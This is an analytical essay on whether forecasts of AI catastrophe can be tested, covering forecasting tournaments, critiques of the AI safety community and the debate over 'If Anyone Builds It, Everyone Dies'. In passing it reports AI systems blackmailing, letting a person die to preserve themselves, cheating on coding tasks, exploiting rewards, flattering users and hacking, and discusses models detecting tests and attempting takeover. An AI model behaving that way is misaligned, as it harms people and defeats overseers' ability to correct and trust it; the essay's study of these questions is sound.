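In his 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular books about robotics and AI. Both groups of writers expect the present world to give way to a much better one, where people will live forever in new bodies. Ancient believers trusted God to bring this about, while the AI authors trust evolution and expect people to copy their minds into machines.

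Ray Kurzweil fits this description well. He calls the singularity humanity's "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread until it fills the universe. Fisher and Severini recount that he answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

Geraci compared texts, which can show that they are alike but not that one tradition caused the other. The likeness may have a different source. Fisher and Severini point to Henry Adams, an American historian who worked out a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the growth of coal production. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His failed prediction shows that a person can arrive at a date for the end of ordinary history by extending a curve.

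The comparison also fits some people much better than others. The writers Geraci studied were confident that the change would be good, as was Yudkowsky until about 2002. The AI safety community grew partly out of his change of mind, and its members mostly think the outcome depends on engineering and politics. But the community still has much in common with an apocalyptic movement, including a small group who believe they understand a coming catastrophe and feel a duty to warn others before it is too late.

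Climate scientists share some of that. They warn of disaster and ask people to change how they live, yet few would call climate science a religion. They have earned trust by making predictions that others could check. When researchers compared 17 older climate projections with later temperatures, all 17 correctly predicted warming and ten matched its rate. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion have no comparable record, and that is a better reason to be cautious about their forecasts than any resemblance to the Book of Revelation.

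Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres trace a different ancestry. They use "TESCREAL" as a collective name for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their thesis that the values behind the pursuit of human-level AI descend from Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, sexism and similar attitudes remain widespread among those who pursue it.

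They build this case by tracing people, institutions and ideas through history. Some of the links are solid. For example, DeepMind's founders met an early investor at the Singularity Summit. Torres goes further and says that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be discussing human-level AI now. The historical record can't establish that, because it covers only what happened, and companies would have had commercial reasons to build general-purpose AI anyway. Knowing where an idea came from also doesn't tell us what each person working on it believes. Torres told Hendrix that some people at DeepMind are critical of this worldview.

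Even a complete history of the idea would not settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle suspected that religion lay behind the theory's appeal. Most astronomers accepted a hot beginning after 1965, when radio engineers detected the radiation it should have left behind. An unflattering origin matters when people have only the believers' word for a claim, because the believers might have accepted it whether or not it was true. It matters much less to someone who can examine the growth models or test the AI systems directly.

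### Bets, prizes and dissent

Some members of the AI safety community have made their beliefs easy to check, which members of a sealed community would have little reason to do. Yudkowsky and Christiano published probabilities for the Mathematical Olympiad before betting on it. Yudkowsky has also bet with an outsider, the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The bet is weaker evidence of conviction than it sounds, because its terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

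In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It gave a 20% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. It put the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control at 15% if such AI arrived by 2070. The largest prizes depended on how far an entry moved these estimates, in either direction, so the contest would have shown whether they could change. But Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt that November, before the contest closed.

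Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays, most of which gave reasons to worry less or to expect AI later. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish won one of the top prizes for arguing that people who expected AI to make them rich or kill them within a few decades would save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. Real interest rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither. Another prizewinner put the chance that AI systems would become deceptive by default below 1%.

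The judges said that they did not endorse everything in the winning essays. The prizes therefore show that a major funder would pay for good criticism, but not that the criticism changed the funder's beliefs or grants. Ahmed and her colleagues would not be reassured, since they count prize competitions among the ways the community reproduces its ideas. Both readings can be right, because a funder that chooses the question and the judges limits the debate but can still reward critics within those limits.

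Critics also publish on the community's own sites, often bluntly. Eric Drexler, whose work on nanotechnology once alarmed Yudkowsky, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the field assumes any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal with drives of its own, an assumption he says "approaches dogma". *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* describes a "rot" in the movement and discourages readers from trusting its leaders or its forums. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* looks forward to a crash that might make members reconsider. Two years before his audit, Garfinkel set out his doubts about the classic arguments for AI risk in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). It appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which many people credit with bringing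 them into the field.

Open disagreement within a community does not amount to outside scrutiny. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about AI escaped some of academia's faults, and perhaps lost some of its strengths, by building their own intellectual community outside universities. The separation is incomplete, however. The sociological study *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026) mapped collaborations on a selection of AI safety publications and found researchers with mixed credentials who connect universities to companies.

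### What the sceptics stand to gain

The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, says that some of the people who warn about AI are company bosses who want regulation to keep out competitors. He may be right, but he invests in AI companies that regulation might slow down, so he also has a financial interest in being sceptical about the danger.

Academic critics compete with the safety community for money and political attention. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which Ahmed's paper and Gebru and Torres's appeared, complained to Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, crowding out other views. When Hendrix asked what might replace the TESCREAL vision of the future, Metcalf answered, "It's so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong." Several papers in the issue had struggled to find a publisher,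 which the editors put down partly to pressure in computer science against criticising the community. The contributors then reviewed one another's work. This doesn't make their papers wrong, but it is close to what they object to in AI safety, where people judge research by others who share their views.

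## Forecasting studies of whether opponents change their minds

A long argument with informed people who disagree is a better test of a belief than review by people who share it. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has organised such arguments about AI and recorded each side's beliefs before and after.

### A tournament that paid for persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on events a year or two away. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate, biology or existential risk in general. They competed in teams for money. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters'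 skill would produce agreed estimates. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had no incentive to persuade others of something false. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for the distant questions participants also had to predict one another's forecasts, and the organisers could check those predictions at once.

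The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would arrive to prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

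The first finding is ambiguous, because an unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous only above some threshold would make the same pattern of forecasts. The second is harder to explain away. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote afterwards that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype, and was unprepared to argue with them.

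Critics of the tournament thought the two sides had not engaged enough. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and McCluskey noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute replied that its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, but it also ran a second study to test the objection.

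### Looking for a question that would move both sides

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who had studied the subject and knew it well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

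The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same way the other group did, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the results.

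All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both medians moved by a fifth, but only the concerned group's moved noticeably in percentage points. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

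The more original part of the study was a search for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of catastrophe. Participants and organisers thought of about 250. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened. A good crux is about an event that would change people's beliefs a lot and has a fair chance of happening. If people are already sure an event won't happen, they learn little when it doesn't.

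The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, while Yael put it at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if the evaluators found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if they did not. Blake's would stay at about 0.2% either way.

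A positive finding would therefore widen the gap between the two to about 30 points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Yael gave a positive finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%. With a compromise probability of about 22%, the expected gap is a little under 22 points, so the best near-term question that 22 people could find in two months would be expected to close about 5% of the disagreement.

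Even that small gain depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If they gave it the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because neither can consistently expect to end up more or less worried. So the more two people agree about what will happen in the near future, the less they can expect those events to narrow their disagreement.

### Agreeing until 2030 and differing about 2100

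In an extreme, invented example of this, two forecasters agree on the probability of everything that might happen by 2030, including a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by then. They also agree that there is a 90% chance of AI far more capable than people before 2100.

The two forecasters differ only about what would follow. The worried forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that such an AI would escape human control and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would kill everyone before 2100. The sceptic puts these chances at 5% and 4%. The worried forecaster's estimate of extinction is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%, which is 125 times the sceptic's estimate of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.18%.

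Suppose that in 2030 AI can do most office work, and both forecasters raise their 90% to 95%. Their estimates of extinction become 23.75% and 0.19%. If AI can't do the work and both lower their 90% to 85%, the estimates become 21.25% and 0.17%. In either case, both forecasters have changed their minds correctly and by the same proportion. They have been equally accurate about everything up to 2030, so we can't tell from their records which of them to believe about extinction.

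The real groups were less alike than this, but they agreed more about what AI would be able to do than about whether it would behave dangerously. These are some of their median forecasts.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a set standard in coding | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| Researchers find a widely accepted solution, in principle, to making AI safe | 5% | 5% |
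| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% |
| AI systems in four fields demonstrably seek means that serve almost any goal, such as resources | 65% | 14% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% |

Some developments that people often argue about, such as the US economy growing by 4% a year or the government requiring testing, would not change the median member's estimate of catastrophe in either group. The groups disagreed sharply about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, with median estimates of 43% and 2%. But ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less and four said neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought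 it would show that dangerous AI was near. An economic test like Paul Christiano's could therefore settle how fast AI takes off but leave people disagreeing about how dangerous it is.

Each group said it would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. If the median superforecaster came to put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly regarded such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, so this need not be blind deference. But each side could still wait for the other to produce evidence while looking for it mainly among people it already trusts.

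### What the two sides disagreed about

Most of the sceptics expected AI to become powerful. They gave a median 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But the median sceptic thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant said 2045. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people. They also thought businesses and governments would take years to adopt the technology or might decide not to.

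They also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone, and thought doing so would be very hard in any case. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were still 32% and 1%.

Over a thousand years, however, the two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. The concerned group placed nearly all of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. Several sceptics objected to being thought complacent, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

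The two groups' forecasts reflected different ways of reasoning. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many untested steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought past rates of change were little help in predicting something so new.

Both sides also multiplied probabilities, but they reached opposite conclusions. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that had to go wrong for humanity to die out, and got a small number. Concerned participants did the same for everything that had to go right for humanity to survive, and found survival unlikely. This method cannot settle the argument, because the answer depends on which outcome the forecaster thinks needs explaining.

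People also don't always correctly predict what would change their minds. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating incidents in which AI killed many people would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than the estimate they had started with. Concerned participants also expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks because of policy. The study had only 22 participants, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that they can't reliably rank most of the cruxes.

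### Scoring the short-term forecasts

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate overall. Across all the risks, it found no significant link between how accurate people had been and how dangerous they thought the future was. These results therefore don't show that either the worried participants or the sceptics were better forecasters.

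On the AI questions, by contrast, both groups had predicted slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
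| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave an 8.6% chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold, close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. The superforecasters did much worse than either man, and their median date for the win was 2035.

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That factor of two to four is a fairer measure of how much this evidence favours the experts on the pace of AI than the product of the four ratios, about 65 to 1. Multiplying them would count a single surprise, the speed of AI progress, four times. The evidence is much less relevant to extinction, because the groups disagreed about that mostly over what powerful AI would do.

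Experts were also further off than superforecasters when technology progressed more slowly than predicted. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

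Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. This result supports the sceptics' habit of assuming slow change, but only as a general policy, since the habit led them to underestimate AI progress. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

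### The 2026 expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The experts disagreed widely, which accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

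In April and May 2026, panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, a system on sale would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, both much later than the AI Futures Project's dates.

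Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups gave a median chance of 80%. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050 and an even chance only by the late 2050s.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. This was still below both medians, but more than 80% of the rise that the median expert expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. The timing of a single model's release can be luck, so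 this result alone is modest evidence that the panel underestimates the pace of progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute had drawn a similar conclusion from an earlier round on AI research. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* said that recent benchmark performance suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute was unusually frank in saying this, since its work depends on people finding expert forecasts useful.

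Some of the panel's questions may err in the other direction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized one that offered three scenarios for the end of 2030. Even the slowest described something close to general AI, so a panellist who expected less had no suitable answer. The question also asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. If every panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, they will all answer 25% for "rapid", even though they think rapid progress has no chance of happening. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics explained the mistake.

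### Whether the sceptics revised

In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. By 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both general AI and an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success, which they expected in 2028 and the experts in 2030. The comparison is at most suggestive, because the two studies recruited different people.

One question allows a fairer test, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered it in mid-2025 and again nine months later. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, moved about twice as far, and the gap between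 the groups halved. They revised in the direction their misses warranted, but it is impossible to say whether they revised enough, because nobody had recorded beforehand how far a given result should move them.

The scale measures importance, not danger, so it can't show whether sceptics changed their minds about extinction. In 2023, however, the eleven sceptics recorded how new evidence would affect their estimates of catastrophe. Their median would stay between 0.10% and 0.12% whether or not AI met the standard in coding or solved novel mathematical problems. A sceptic who kept the same estimate after the Olympiad result was therefore doing what the group had said it would do. The result should still have made them doubt a date as late as 2450.

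A low starting estimate also limits how much anyone can expect to raise it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. The sceptics named events that would raise their estimates to about 1%, including METR finding dangerous abilities and two escalating incidents in which AI killed people. They thought these events very unlikely, but their belief was still open to evidence, because they had said what would change it.

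One of the milder events on the list may already have happened. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after it had sought power, which included hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic's estimate was 5%. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to meet the hacking condition, but it is less clear that OpenAI's response amounted to disabling them. Nobody seems to have published new estimates from the same eleven sceptics since then. If they decided that the event had occurred, their own figures imply that their median risk estimate should rise to 0.2%, which is twice its starting value and a hundredth of the concerned group's final 20%.

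## The charge that the case for AI doom cannot be tested, 2022 to 2025

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said it would now focus on warning the public and governments about extinction from AI. Matthew Barnett, who had argued the year before that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic, wrote a critical reply. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of extinction this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while Barnett put it below 20%. He objected mainly to MIRI's method, arguing that anyone whose model of the world supports such a sweeping claim should be able to use it to predict something new that will happen before the predicted extinction. He knew of no major prediction MIRI had made about AI that had been confirmed in twenty years.

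Yudkowsky answered that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps on the way, which is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Barnett replied that chemists and physicists have strong evidence about where their systems end up, and that nobody has comparable evidence about AI. Another participant pointed out that someone who can forecast an endpoint well can usually forecast some of the path too. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month.

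One defender of MIRI's outlook did predict that researchers would continue to have no clear theory of how to make AI safe. This could turn out to be false, but testing it wouldn't show which side is right, because the worried and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study thought a widely accepted solution by 2030 equally unlikely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own forecasts were more specific than MIRI's, thought Barnett was misusing the idea of falsifiability. He argued that if two theories predict the same observations, neither can be tested against the other, and it is unfair to fault only one of them for this. He said MIRI had made plenty of testable claims against people who thought human-level AI was impossible or very distant. In his view, MIRI's critics had since accepted that such AI was coming and now denied only that it would kill everyone, a position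 that made the same predictions as MIRI's theory until it was nearly too late.

A reader objected using the example of the claim that Jesus will return, which could be confirmed tomorrow but would not be refuted by a day without a return. Kokotajlo answered that each such day is still slight evidence against the claim. This is true only if the believer gives some probability to a return that day, and MIRI mostly declines to give dates. Still, Kokotajlo was right that a claim isn't false just because it can't be tested. If observation can't yet distinguish between two theories, the argument depends on how plausible each was to begin with. Barnett started from the long record of technologies that did not end the world, while MIRI started from its arguments about what a superintelligence would want.

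### The case against the book

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expanded the complaint into an attack on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had published that September. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences that nobody chose, and that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

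Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's approach closer to theology than to science. Since no superintelligence exists to study, they ask for a theory that can also be tested on weaker systems. They say the book offers parables instead, including one about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of dismissing friendly behaviour as an act while treating bad behaviour as revealing. They also say that the pair failed to foresee language models and then declared each new result compatible with what they had always thought. They object, too, to the book's sharp line between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us, and "after", when any mistake is fatal. If that line is real, nobody can test a safety method under the conditions where it matters.

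All three critics have a large stake in the answer. They founded Mechanize, whose stated long-term goal is "to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy", and a halt to AI development would end the company's business. When readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this, Barnett answered that he had argued against AI doom since at least 2023, before he thought of starting a company. His 2024 reply to MIRI supports his account.

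Others in the same discussion of Barnett and colleagues pointed out that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and would struggle to raise money if it announced that the danger was small. Yudkowsky replied that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He added that he had changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s, without losing his job. Both times he had come to take the danger more seriously, so these changes don't show what would happen if he came to take it less seriously.

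### What the theory says about today's AI

The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of alien drives would lead one to expect. In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several companies' models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler. ChatGPT became excessively flattering after an update, and chatbots drew some users into delusions.

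Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that it is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. disputes the "human" part. GPT-4o developed a fascination with spirals and got users to post about them, and some Claude models showed a similar interest. Grok turned into "MechaHitler" after being instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, and hardly any person would react that way. These are better examples of alien behaviour than most of the book's six, but it takes a further argument to get from such strange habits to a drive that would lead an AI to kill everyone.

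*AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a more useful prediction. Current models readily answer no when asked whether they should drive people into psychosis, yet models have encouraged delusions anyway. On this account, the models know the rules but don't act on them, much as Yudkowsky had argued in the dispute over GPT-4. This claim about existing systems would be wrong if the behaviour faded as models understood more. The charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts nothing about earlier systems is therefore too strong, although they never said how often they expected such behaviour.

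Yudkowsky and Soares deserve less credit for predicting that AI would exploit badly chosen rewards, because researchers had seen it happen before MIRI existed. A forum reader cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles near its starting point and collected the reward on every lap. A Lego robot in a 2004 paper, rewarded for staying on a track, learned to drive back and forth along a straight stretch. These cases support the book's general warning that developers may not get what they train for, but they aren't evidence of special insight by Yudkowsky and Soares, since experts in the field already knew about the problem.

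The theory's main support is an analogy with evolution. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food because it led their ancestors to eat well. Once technology gave people new options, such as Oreos, the small gap between what evolution rewarded and what they wanted became large. He expects today's helpful AI to change in the same way.

Barnett and colleagues think evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a child, who will very probably condemn lending at interest if everyone around them does. A reader answered that developers do adjust every connection, but only through a simple scoring rule chosen partly by guesswork, so their control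 is much cruder than it sounds. Both points are reasonable, but neither analogy shows how far a trained AI's goals will drift from what its makers intended. An analogy can't support the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares, who call a good match "vanishingly unlikely".

### How much a friendly chatbot proves

Suppose there are three theories about AI trained by current methods. The first is that training gives it alien drives that overlap only partly with helpfulness. The second is that it absorbs human drives, good and bad, from human writing. The third is that developers can easily make it nice. Under all three, we would expect a polite chatbot, because developers train for politeness and would struggle to sell a rude one. If each theory gives a 99% chance of a polite answer to an ordinary question, then even a million polite answers are no evidence for any one theory over the others.

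Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right to discount ordinary friendliness. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would cast doubt on a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since the cookies might be poisoned. But we trust the colleague because we know from long experience that very few people poison their co-workers, not because of the cookies. We have no such experience with superintelligent AI.

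The same reasoning limits what hostile behaviour can prove. In the table, the three theories start out equally likely. The probabilities in the second column are invented, and the others are calculated from them.

| Theory | Chance of seeing blackmail or cheating in tests | Belief after seeing it | Belief after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | 60% | 50% | 22% |
| Human drives | 50% | 42% | 28% |
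| Easy to make nice | 10% | 8% | 50% |

The six cases count mostly against the theory that making AI nice is easy. They favor the theory of alien drives only slightly over the theory of human drives, because both led us to expect trouble. Both sides could claim the cases because they compared the theory of alien drives with different alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares compared it with the belief, which they attribute to AI companies, that making AI nice is easy, while Barnett and colleagues compared it with the theory of human drives.

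The last column shows that if years of testing had turned up no blackmail or cheating, someone with these numbers should have cut their belief in alien drives by a third. One reader of the debate was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have changed their minds at all. Nobody can check this now, because they did not say beforehand what they would conclude from such results.

The critics have a stronger point when they cite good behaviour in unfamiliar situations than when they cite politeness. Millions of people ask AI questions that its developers never anticipated, and developers keep giving it new tools. If a theory holds that good behaviour breaks down outside training, then good behaviour in these situations should be somewhat less likely under that theory. For example, if the chance of good behaviour after such a change is 80% with alien drives and 95% with human drives,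 someone who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of alien drives from 50% to about 46% after seeing it. Repeated successes would lower it further, but by less than their number suggests if the same few models produce them all.

The human-drives theory isn't especially comforting either. S.K. said that making such an AI safe could be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. Another reader thought a single superintelligent human would be dangerous simply because of selfish preferences, which is a reason to worry but no longer the book's argument.

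### One try

The book draws a line between "before" and "after" on the grounds that engineers can learn from a failure only if they survive it. By this reasoning, methods they test on weak AI have to work the first time on AI strong enough to kill them.

Barnett and colleagues answer that there will be many stages in between. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through similar stages, when it can sometimes resist control but people can still find and fix its faults. OpenAI made its models far more obedient in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any grand solution. The book compares slow progress to raising unfriendly dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however long that takes. The critics reply, fairly, that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed matters.

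However, their own forecast has the problem they find in the book, because it too concerns AI more powerful than any that exists and its evidence comes entirely from weaker systems. Both theories would lead us to expect developers to make early models more obedient, so this success is weak evidence for one over the other. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* unkindly describes the plan as training an AI until it "mostly acts nice superficially" and then praying that this lasts. Someone who trusts in gradual correction can also count every repaired fault as a success, and only a fault that killed everyone would refute them.

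S.K. explains the lack of takeover attempts by saying that no current model could win, so a model would gain nothing by trying. Taken alone, this auxiliary assumption is a good one because it leads to a new prediction. A model that believes it *could* win should sometimes try, and researchers can create that belief in a simulation. But S.K. also says that the best models can probably tell when they are being tested. Someone who holds both assumptions can attribute good behaviour in the real world to the model's inability to win and good behaviour in a test to its having noticed the test, so no good behaviour would count against the theory. Either assumption may be true, but people who use both should not treat misbehaviour in tests as strong support for the theory unless they would also treat its absence as some evidence against it.

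The writer Freddie deBoer objects more broadly, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, that runaway AI has no agreed definition, so nobody could ever show that a prediction of it was wrong. This is a fair criticism of much loose talk about the singularity, but less so of the growth models, which specify what people would have to measure. But those models don't cover whether the resulting AI would want to harm anyone, and that part of the forecast remains much vaguer.

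### Crying wolf

A related complaint is that safety advocates have already raised false alarms. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems that did not end the world. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the warnings claimed.

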